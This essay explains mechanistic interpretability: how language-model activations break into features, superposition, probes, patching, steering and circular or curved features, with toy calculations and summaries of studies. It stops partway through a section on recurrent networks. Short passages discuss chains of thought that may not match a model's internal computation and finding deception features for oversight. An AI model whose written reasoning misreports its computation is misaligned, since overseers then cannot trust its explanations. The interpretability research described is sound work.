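# Compositional features in neural network activations and what they show about a model's reasoning

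## What the question asks

Compositional features are meaningful parts of a neural network's internal state, such as one for "spider" or one for "this text is in French", that combine to express more than any of them expresses alone. Whether networks have such parts is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the numbers inside a trained network to work out what it computes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

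The networks here are language models, which take in text and predict how it continues. People who oversee a model can usually read only what it writes, but much of its reasoning is never written down, as Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out. If the model's internal state broke down into parts that a person could recognise, an overseer could follow the unwritten reasoning too. "Reasoning" here means a chain of intermediate results, each depending on earlier ones, that ends in an answer. Whether a model thinks in any richer sense is a separate question.

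### Tokens, layers and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are chunks of text. A common word is often one token, while a rarer word is often split into several. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions in the text, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The other half, called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither half overwrites the vector it works on. Each computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so that the vector at any position is a running sum. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it like this:

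rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector after layer i, aᵢ is what attention added, mᵢ is what the MLP added, and r₀ is the token's starting vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and all layers pass information through it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the model's prediction of the next token. A forward pass is one complete run through the layers, ending in one prediction.

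An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network computes at one layer and one token position. In the residual stream, this list has hundreds of numbers per position in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Such lists are too long to read by eye, so researchers treat a list of n numbers as an arrow in n-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one. The dot product of an activation x and a direction v measures how far x points along v. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

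As a toy example in three dimensions, take the activation x = (3, 1, 2) and the direction v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Their dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. If v were the direction for "spider", the readout, 3.4, would be the amount of "spider" in this activation. The network's own layers also compute dot products, because they receive information from the residual stream through matrices, and multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking many dot products at once.

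### Why single neurons make poor units

Neurons are the obvious candidates for meaningful parts. In a transformer they sit inside the MLP, which expands the residual stream into a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long), applies a nonlinear function to the entries of that list, and reduces the result to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single entry of the residual stream has no particular meaning. A single neuron might have one, because the nonlinear function gives neurons a special status that the residual stream's entries lack.

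A single neuron may well respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the textbook example, a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images to excite the neuron, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it does not track some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they make a network harder to analyze. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, which no one can examine separately.

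The usual explanation is that a network has far more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction spanning many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this account for transformers and adds that some neurons still represent a single concept, perhaps one of the most frequent or important.

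The case against neurons is weaker than it was a few years ago. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as the units that special-purpose methods learn, and that neurons mix meanings mainly when they are less active. Arora and colleagues needed at most a few hundred neurons to trace how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as few as the same analysis needs with learned units. But in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched one model for small groups of neurons that work together, and the groups they found at least partly explain only 10.3% of the prompts they kept for testing. Some of the unexplained prompts may reflect the limits of the search.

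Neurons are sometimes good units, but a researcher cannot assume this in advance. Working with directions still allows for them, since a single neuron is the direction with a 1 in one entry and a 0 in all the others.

### Two places where a model can reason

Suppose a model must complete "(3 + 4) * 2 =". The natural way is to first compute 7, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model answers immediately, it must do the whole calculation in one forward pass, and the 7 must be somewhere in the residual stream, because that is the only channel between layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses this example to argue that models need some kind of internal working memory.

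A model can also write out the calculation, as in "3 + 4 is 7, and 7 times 2 is 14." It produces this text one token at a time. After each token, the text so far becomes the input for another forward pass. Such text, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. Here, a reader can see the intermediate result, 7, in the text.

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and a result computed near the top cannot reach the lower layers, either at the same position or at later ones. Once the model has written the result as a token, such as "7", that token enters the next pass at the bottom, and all the layers can process it. This is a reason to write out the steps of a long calculation, but it doesn't apply to short calculations that fit in a single pass.

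An explanation of the computation in a single forward pass may not explain a written chain of thought, and vice versa. Each token in a chain of thought comes from a forward pass, whose computation the text may describe well, badly or not at all. Suppose a model answers a question about web-spinning animals by writing "Spiders spin webs, and spiders have eight legs, so the answer is 8." Later passes may have relied on the written word "spiders", or the first pass over the question may have already computed the answer, in which case the explanation made no difference. The text is the same in both cases, and every statement in it is true. Conversely, a perfect map of the activations at a single token would not explain why a model abandons an approach halfway through a long written proof.

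### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers have one basic tool for reading activations and three for changing them.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from activations. For example, a probe might learn to tell texts that hint at a spider from texts that hint at some other animal. One simple way to build this probe is to average the activations over many texts that hint at a spider, then subtract the average over texts about many kinds of animals. The difference is a direction, and the dot product of an activation with that direction gives the readout. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the technical paper behind Anthropic's article, builds probes for unstated concepts in much this way.

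A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information. Anthropic compares information that is present but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation during a forward pass and observing the output.

Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with a value from elsewhere, usually from a run on a different prompt. For example, a researcher could ask a model how many legs the animal that makes honey has, copy an activation from that run into a run that asks the same about the animal that spins webs, and see whether the answer moves from 8 towards 6.

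Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations at a chosen strength. For example, a researcher might add the "spider" direction while a model writes about gardening and check whether the text mentions spiders. In the toy case above, adding 2v to x raises the readout from 3.4 to 5.4.

Ablation removes part of an activation, as when subtracting 3.4v from x reduces the readout to zero. Researchers can likewise remove a real "spider" direction while the model answers the question about webs, and check whether "8" is still its top answer. They also ablate neurons by setting them to zero or to their average value over many texts. The average is often safer, because setting a neuron to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use.

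That last worry applies to all interventions, because any large enough change will alter the output. An altered output therefore means little without a comparison. When Shilov and colleagues ablated six neurons that they suspected of making words that start with a vowel more likely after "an", they also ablated six randomly chosen neurons as a comparison.

### What a "yes" would look like

The correct continuation of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" is "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but a person would naturally identify the spider first and then recall how many legs it has. If a model answers correctly in a single forward pass, what would have to be true inside it for compositional features to explain the answer?

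Some part of the activation would have to stand for the spider. It should be present whenever a text implies a spider, whether the clue is a web or Miss Muffet, and absent when the text implies a bee. It would also have to combine with another part that stands for "number of legs". The spider part should lead to "arachnid" when combined with a request for the animal's class, and the legs part should lead to "6" when combined with an ant part. Finally, changing the spider part should change the answer in the way its meaning predicts. Replacing spider with ant should give 6, not just any answer other than 8. It did in one published experiment, which a later section describes.

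A correct answer alone establishes none of this. The model might have learned a direct association from "legs" and "webs" to "8" during training, without representing the spider at all. It might also represent the spider but still get its answer from the direct association. Even a clear "yes" would identify variables in the computation without explaining the algorithm that links them. For example, knowing that the network stores "spider" at some layer does not explain how it got there from "spins webs".

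### Five claims

The example runs together several things that a researcher has to establish separately. Spelled out, "compositional features show how a model reasons" makes five claims:

1. Activations decompose into features.
2. Features compose, so that the network can express a complex content by combining simpler ones.
3. Present methods find the right features.
4. The model computes with those features.
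5. The written chain of thought reports the same reasoning.

Each of these can fail while others hold. A network might have a clean feature for "spider" and another for "legs" but treat "spider legs" as a third, unrelated item. It would then have features but no composition. Composition might also work for some contents and fail for others. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) points out that adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector describes a scene with both animals but does not record which one is sitting on the other.

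The network might also have features that compose, while the tools for finding them return something else. The most popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of candidate features from many activations, and the entries may reflect the learning procedure as much as the network. A method could also find a real feature that records part of the model's computation without influencing it.

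Different claims about a feature need different evidence. An accurate probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, but not that the model computes with it. Wattenberg and Viégas note that in several systems the best vector for predicting a behaviour differs from the best vector for controlling it. A successful intervention is better evidence about the computation, but it is weak evidence that the method has found exactly the right feature, because an imprecise vector can change the answer if it overlaps enough with whatever the network uses.

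The claim about written reasoning depends least on the others. It could be false for a model whose activations decompose cleanly into features, if the model's explanations leave out what its activations show. A version of it could also hold if the feature account turned out to be wrong, since a written explanation can be right about which consideration determined an answer whatever form the underlying computation takes.

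## What a feature is and why it might be a direction

Whether activations decompose into features depends on what counts as a feature. Every definition in use would probably include "spider", but the definitions disagree on less clear cases, and researchers often switch between them without saying so.

### Four definitions

The broadest definition treats a feature as a property of the input. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) define a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, such as 1 if the text is about dogs and 0 if it isn't. Features in this sense exist whether or not any model represents them. This definition suits mathematics, but it is too broad. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) object that such a definition would make a blend of "cat" and "car" a feature in the same sense as "cat".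 Limiting features to properties that people understand would be too narrow, they argue, because a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised.

Under a second definition, a feature is a variable in the network's computation, an intermediate result that later steps depend on. This definition matters most for reasoning. One example, from Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), is a loop counter, which tracks how many times a procedure has run. A network might need such a counter even though it corresponds to nothing in the text.

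Much practical work uses a third definition, in which a feature is an entry in a sparse dictionary. The dictionary is a long list of directions learned from many activations, and adding up a few of them, each scaled by the right amount, roughly reproduces any given activation. Smith calls each of these directions an atom and uses "feature" only for what the atom stands for.

Elhage and colleagues lean towards a fourth definition: a feature is a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. On this view, smaller networks have to share neurons between features because they have too few to give each feature its own. The researchers admit that the definition is slightly circular and say they are not attached to it. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how large the network must be.

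In one of Smith's examples, these definitions give different answers. A network takes coloured shapes as input, in three colours and three kinds of shape, and has one variable for each colour and one for each kind of shape. If features are variables of the computation, the network has only six, and it handles red triangles by combining two of them. If features are properties of the input, "red triangle" is a feature just as "red" is. A dictionary with six entries might find the six variables, but a larger one might learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, and all nine would look perfectly interpretable. It is unclear whether a much larger network would have a neuron for red triangles.

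A probe for "red triangle" would succeed on this network, but that wouldn't show that the network has a separate "red triangle" feature, because the probe only has to detect that "red" and "triangle" are both strong. Conversely, the loop counter is a real variable in the computation, but a researcher who judged it by the texts that activate it would probably mistake it for noise.

### The linear representation hypothesis

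Whatever features are, the most common view of how networks store them is the linear representation hypothesis:

x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ

Here x is the activation, m is the number of features, zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the current text, and vᵢ is that feature's direction. For any one text, most of the strengths are zero. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. The network may take many nonlinear steps to compute a strength, for example to work out whether a text implies a spider.

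The formula holds for any network if there is no restriction on what counts as a feature. For example, if each neuron's activation is a feature and the neuron's axis is its direction, the formula is exactly true. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they note that a nonlinear code can be redescribed as a linear one with "more exotic features". The hypothesis therefore has content only if it is combined with some restriction on features. Elhage and colleagues require decomposability, which means that the meaning of each feature must not depend on the values of the others. A polysemantic neuron doesn't meet this requirement, because its activation may mean "cat" or "car" depending on what else is active.

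Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that the formula above holds. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x gives the feature's strength zᵢ, to within a small error ε.

The vector used to measure a feature's strength can differ from the vector added to the activation when the feature is present. Suppose the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the "cat" direction is 2.6, which is too high because the two directions overlap. Using (1, −0.75) instead gives the correct strength, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, because that vector is at right angles to "happy". This may partly explain why, as Wattenberg and Viégas noted,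 the best vector for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for controlling it. Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors for one feature can even be almost at right angles to each other, though not if all the vectors have length one and the error is very small.

### Three features in a plane

With two features in two dimensions, correct probe vectors exist whenever the two directions are distinct and not exactly opposite. Things get harder when features outnumber dimensions, which is what superposition means. The smallest interesting case has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

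v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three directions is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the activation is v₁, and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative numbers are interference, because features 2 and 3 are absent but their readouts are not zero. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here it changes the readouts to 1, 0 and 0, which are all correct.

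If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. After the cut-off they are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If feature 2 has strength 0.3 instead, the readouts are 0.85, −0.2 and −0.65, and the cut-off erases feature 2. The activation still contains the information about feature 2, because no other combination of at most two positive strengths gives the same activation, but this decoder cannot recover it.

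If all three features are equally active, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active. No decoder can tell these two cases apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red, with strengths (1/3, 0, 0), maps to the same point as a salmon pink, with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3).

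So the scheme works when few features are active at once, which is why sparsity matters. Suppose each of the three features is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others. Then only about 1% of the texts with at least one active feature have more than one. If each feature were active in half of all texts, the figure would be 57%. Features of language are plausibly sparse, since hardly any texts mention spiders or are in Welsh.

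Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to squeeze five artificial features of varying importance into two dimensions and then rebuild them. When all the features were active all the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the cut-off at zero never kept more features than they had dimensions. Superposition can therefore arise in training, though Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

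Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence of superposition than they may seem. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two features in two dimensions. The features' directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition, because there are only as many features as dimensions and the features do not interfere with each other.

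### How many features fit

Fitting three features into two dimensions gains only one extra feature, but the gain grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to each other, while the number of directions that are nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with d.

Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. Feature strengths lie between −1 and 1, and the error must stay below ε for every possible combination of active features. For a fixed ε, ignoring constant factors, the answers are as follows.

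| How the features are read | Neurons |
|---|---|
| One fixed linear probe per feature | k² log m is enough; at least (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary |
| A suitable nonlinear procedure | k log(m/k) is enough |

The figure for nonlinear reading comes from compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a mostly-zero list of numbers from a few measurements.

Choosing the m feature directions at random shows that about k² log m neurons are enough. Once the number of neurons, d, reaches roughly (log m)/μ², it is likely that no two directions have a dot product larger than μ. With k features active, the interference in any readout is then at most kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the interference within ε and makes d about k² (log m)/ε². The lower bound shows that no other arrangement does much better. With too few neurons, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes by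 more than ε/k. It follows by counting that so many features interfere with some single feature that k of them push its readout the same way. When those k features are active, that readout is wrong by more than ε.

The number of neurons needed grows much faster with the number of features active at once than with the number in the vocabulary. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles k² log m. Ten times as many active features require about a hundred times as many neurons for linear reading and roughly ten times as many for nonlinear reading.

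The two rows of the table differ because an activation can contain more than the next layer can use in one step. Of all the sets of strengths that would produce the activation, the standard nonlinear procedure picks the one with the smallest total size. A single layer has no obvious way to run such a search. A network could therefore satisfy the formula while holding features that no linear probe reads reliably, so a failed linear probe doesn't show that the feature is absent.

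Shi and colleagues show this with two features in a single dimension, where the activation is z₁ − z₂ and each feature is on or off. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with a cut-off at zero explains about 99% if each feature is on 1% of the time.

Garg and colleagues also show that giving each probe an offset and a cut-off does not substantially reduce the number of neurons needed. This is consistent with the 99%, because their bound covers every combination of active features, including the worst, while the 99% is an average over texts in which features rarely clash. The difference between the worst case and the average can be large. For on-off features read with a cut-off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that good arrangements of m features in d neurons can handle on the order of √d active features in the worst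 case, and on the order of d/log m when the active features are random. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, that is about 100 against about 700, ignoring constant factors. Active features in real text are neither random nor chosen to confuse a decoder, so we can't tell from either number how many a language model can handle. Both numbers also assume the best arrangements, which training may not find.

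### The argument for directions

Capacity results show that a network could store its features as directions. The case that networks really do so goes roughly like this:

1. Later layers read activations through dot products, so a direction is the cheapest shared format for information that many layers use.
2. Linear probes can read many properties from activations.
3. Adding and subtracting activations often has the effect of adding and subtracting their contents.
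4. Adding a direction to an activation often changes the output in the way its supposed meaning predicts.
5. So networks store features as directions.

Elhage and colleagues argue that representing features as directions is efficient. Most of a network's arithmetic is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction immediately, whereas unpacking a nonlinear code takes extra layers. They add that separate directions may help a network apply what it has learned about a feature to new combinations. These arguments make directions likely but not necessary. A model with dozens of layers has enough of them to unpack a nonlinear code, and Elhage and colleagues describe their claim that such codes are generally inefficient as an intuition.

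There is plenty of evidence from probes. Garg and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, who showed in 2016 that linear classifiers could extract properties such as the presence of a cat more easily from deeper layers of vision models. Later work extracted the sentiment of a text and the state of a game. But these findings only show linear accessibility. Garg and colleagues leave open when a nonlinear code might also be read linearly, so a successful probe does not establish the formula.

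Vector arithmetic tests the formula more directly. For example, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", although Elhage and colleagues also cite a paper that disputes this result. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on images. They added an image network's activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the activations for a picture of both. They found the same effect in ten further examples, but not when they added the raw pixels instead. The sample is small, but the contrast with pixels suggests that the network creates the additive structure.

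Klindt and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect features to be directions. If the data come from a set of underlying variables, and a network learns to classify the data perfectly, then its activations must be a linear function of those variables, provided that every variable matters for the task and the activations preserve all the information about the variables. These conditions are demanding, and the theorem also assumes that the world is divided into such variables, which is part of the dispute.

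Steering is the best evidence that directions affect a model's computation. Despite his doubts, Smith counts the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request among the robust examples. But a commenter on Smith's essay reports testing steering on many concepts with collaborators and finding that it worked poorly for many of them.

Together, these premises make a good case that networks store *many* features as directions. They don't support a stronger claim because they are qualified with "many" and "often."

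### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith distinguishes a weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all of them are. He considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative. Finding more features that are directions does little to confirm the strong version, because researchers find them by looking for directions, and they may not be typical of how the network handles information.

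He also points out that much research makes a further, unstated assumption, monosemanticity, which is that each atom has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. Together with the strong linear hypothesis, this implies what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, that a long enough list of atoms and their meanings would completely describe the model. Either assumption could hold without the other. For example, the network might use only atoms, but many of them could be as hard to understand as the loop counter.

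Smith's deeper objection is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can know something without representing it explicitly anywhere. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of how its parts work together, even though no single part represents the rule. The chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may choose move A over move B because a long search gave A a better result. Nothing inside it has to represent the reasons for that choice. Likewise, saying that a network has an Arabic feature only partly explains how it recognises Arabic. The feature might respond to the alphabet or to the grammar, and which one depends on the computation that produces the feature.

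The best reply starts from the architecture. Another commenter suggests that we should expect directions wherever a layer both combines contents and makes decisions about them, because a flat boundary between two decisions has exactly one direction perpendicular to it. In a plain MLP, each neuron responds to a single dot product, so whatever it acts on is a direction by construction. The results of tacit knowledge still have to reach later layers, and the residual stream is the only route. Smith grants in a footnote that a chess program must at some point have a variable for the move it chooses, and he would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

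This reply does show that a model can't easily pass on a result for immediate use unless some direction carries it, but that is much weaker than the strong hypothesis. As Smith says in the same footnote, a variable for a decision does not also represent the reasons behind it. The direction a neuron reads may also have no meaning of its own, and a group of neurons may jointly read something that no single direction captures, such as a position on a circle. In the spider example, "spider" could be an explicit direction in the residual stream while the step from "spins webs" to "spider" is tacit in the weights.

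One commenter doubts that present techniques can distinguish a network that violates the strong linear hypothesis from one that satisfies it with features nobody can interpret. Smith agrees that a test would be difficult, but thinks that if the strong hypothesis is true, large enough dictionaries should converge on one fixed set of true features. In 2024 he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

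The weak hypothesis is enough for finding a direction for deception in a model that happens to have one, but researchers need the strong hypothesis to certify a model as safe by listing all its features and finding none that are dangerous.

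## Features that need more than one direction

The formula in the previous section gives each feature one direction and one strength, which represents some concepts poorly. The days of the week, for example, form a loop, so Sunday should be as close to Monday as it is to Saturday. This is impossible if the seven days are placed in order along a straight line. They can be spaced evenly around a circle, but that requires two dimensions.

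### When two dimensions make one feature

Any two ordinary features span a plane, so a truly two-dimensional feature needs a stricter definition. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, treat a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each text in which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits the list into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

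- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place are roughly like this, so "location" is really two features.
- The parts are never active together. Breeds of dog are like this if each breed has its own direction and a text is about one breed at a time.

A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible. The days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, come close to this. However the axes are turned, knowing a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the two coordinates are far from independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven points, so no single readout is zero on most days. Real activations never meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how closely each feature meets them.

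The definition looks only at statistics. It cannot tell whether a network uses the two dimensions as a unit, which takes an intervention.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. They grouped each autoencoder's dictionary entries by similar direction, rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, and two others did the same for the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a larger model, had circles for days and months. The researchers first picked out the GPT-2 circles by eye, but an automatic ranking by irreducibility also placed them 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, among 1,000 groups.

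A circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving forward in time becomes a rotation. Suppose the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6, and day n is placed at an angle of n × 360/7 degrees, so that consecutive days are about 51.4 degrees apart. Saturday is then at 257.1 degrees, the point (−0.22, −0.97). Finding the day two days after Saturday means rotating by another 102.9 degrees, which gives 360 degrees, the point (1, 0), where Monday is. On a straight line, 5 + 2 gives 7, which is not a day, so the network would need another step to subtract 7.

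Engels and colleagues tested models on weekday and month arithmetic, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have circular features for weekdays and months without being able to calculate with them.

The researchers then intervened on the two larger models. At the token for the starting day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new day almost as much as replacing the entire activation did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle that match no day, and Mistral's answer changed with the angle. Intermediate times also had intermediate positions on the circle,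 with "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side of Monday.

These experiments show that the models read the starting day from the circle, but not that they then rotate it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) find that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds numbers as it would for any sum. When asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching activations from month questions into sums produced the expected total in over 60% of cases (sometimes with an extra 100 added, as in 114) and never produced a month.

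Feucht and colleagues also found no circle of months at the layer and token where the model combines its two inputs. A circle for the answer appears only several layers later. This model therefore uses the month circle to represent the question and the answer, but does the arithmetic elsewhere. This is a reason to be careful about inferring an algorithm from a shape, although the study covers only one model and others may work differently. The sum still needs more than one direction because it lies on several circles of its own, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

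### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, had already found circles like these in the way models represent ordinary numbers. They describe the activation for a whole number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fixed matrix that turns the nine numbers in brackets into a full-length activation. The first number grows steadily with a, while the others trace circles. With only one circle, the shape would be an ordinary helix, like a spring. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 37 and 47 share a point on it. They also share points on the circles with periods 2 and 5, and differ only in the first number and on the circle with period 100.

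To test the helix formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its values into GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, in place of real activations and measured how much this raised the score of the correct sum. Patching in the real activation raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. The nine directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than the nine directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so the representation of numbers probably has more structure than the formula includes.

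### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies a quantity that the model has to compute because it isn't written in the prompt. To predict text with a fixed line width, a model must determine where each line ends. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In one prompt, the earlier lines imply a limit of 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Counting the space before each word, "tin" would bring the line to 46 and fit, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum".

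The model uses more than one direction to store the number of characters so far, although a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance in that count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. (A curve or curved surface of this kind is called a manifold.) Swapping in the average for a different count, within only those six dimensions, changed whether the model broke the line.

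Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the model to represent the count along a curve, one of which is resolution. If 150 counts lay along a straight ray, either the activations for high counts would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. A curve can keep the counts apart while the activations stay at about the same magnitude.

The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this in attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, which compare positions by taking dot products. If both quantities lay on a line, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 and a width of 50 would give 2,250, and a count of 100 and a width of 150 would give 15,000, but neither product determines how much room is left. If both are angles on a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the difference between the angles, so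 it depends only on the characters remaining. Rotating one circle slightly makes the dot product largest when, say, five characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads whose matrices line up the vector for each character count almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger line width. A single head would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets between count and width.

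### How curves add up

Curved features might seem to rule out additive composition, but they don't. In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) defines superposition for concepts of any shape:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ)

Here zᵢ is the value of concept i, such as "Saturday" or "1975", and φᵢ is a function that maps this value to a point on the concept's own curve or surface. The last term covers everything else in the text. For a text about a Saturday in 1975, the activation is the sum of a point on the weekday circle, a point on the curve for years, and this last term. The functions φᵢ can be arbitrarily nonlinear, as long as the model adds their outputs. The formula in the previous section is the special case in which every φᵢ(zᵢ) is a strength times a fixed direction.

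Modell fitted a curve for time in Llama 2-7b's activations, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books, with half held back for testing. Adding points from this curve to the activations had some success in moving the model's stated release dates towards the chosen years. The effect depended on the layer and the target year, and disappeared by layer 20 of 32.

A curve in a d-dimensional subspace can also be written as a sum of d fixed directions with varying strengths. The weekday circle, for example, is cos(θ) times one direction plus sin(θ) times another. Treating these directions as two separate features violates Elhage and colleagues' requirement that the meaning of one feature must not depend on the value of another. A cosine of −0.22 means Wednesday if the sine is positive and Saturday if it is negative, so only the pair has a stable meaning.

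### How a dictionary cuts up a curve

A sparse autoencoder cannot represent a pair of directions as one item. It has to rebuild each activation from as few latents (dictionary entries) as possible, and each latent can only add a positive amount of one direction. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild any point on a circle, but most points need two of them. With 40 latents spaced evenly around the circle, some latent is always within 4.5 degrees of the right direction, so a single latent can rebuild any point with an error of at most 8%. Training therefore favours many similar latents over a few that span the plane.

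Gurnee and colleagues began with a dictionary of this general type, and ten of its latents covered the curve for character counts. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, one latent that responds to counts of about 35 to 55 and another that responds to about 45 to 65 were both active. Combining neighbouring latents in this way closely reproduces the curve for all 150 counts. Someone who looked at the latents one by one would see ten separate features, and might not recognise that they relate to counting. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, which adapts the line-breaking task to openly available models, reports that automatic labels for such latents often omit their role in counting.

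The ten latents and the single curve are both accurate descriptions, but the curve is simpler because "rotate the count to match the width" replaces a large table of connections between latents. A dictionary may also split features that are not curves, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Sizes instead of directions

All the features so far stay in a fixed subspace, where a researcher can find and change them. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with no fixed subspace. The researchers trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them in order. These networks read one token at a time and store all the information they keep from earlier tokens in a single vector.

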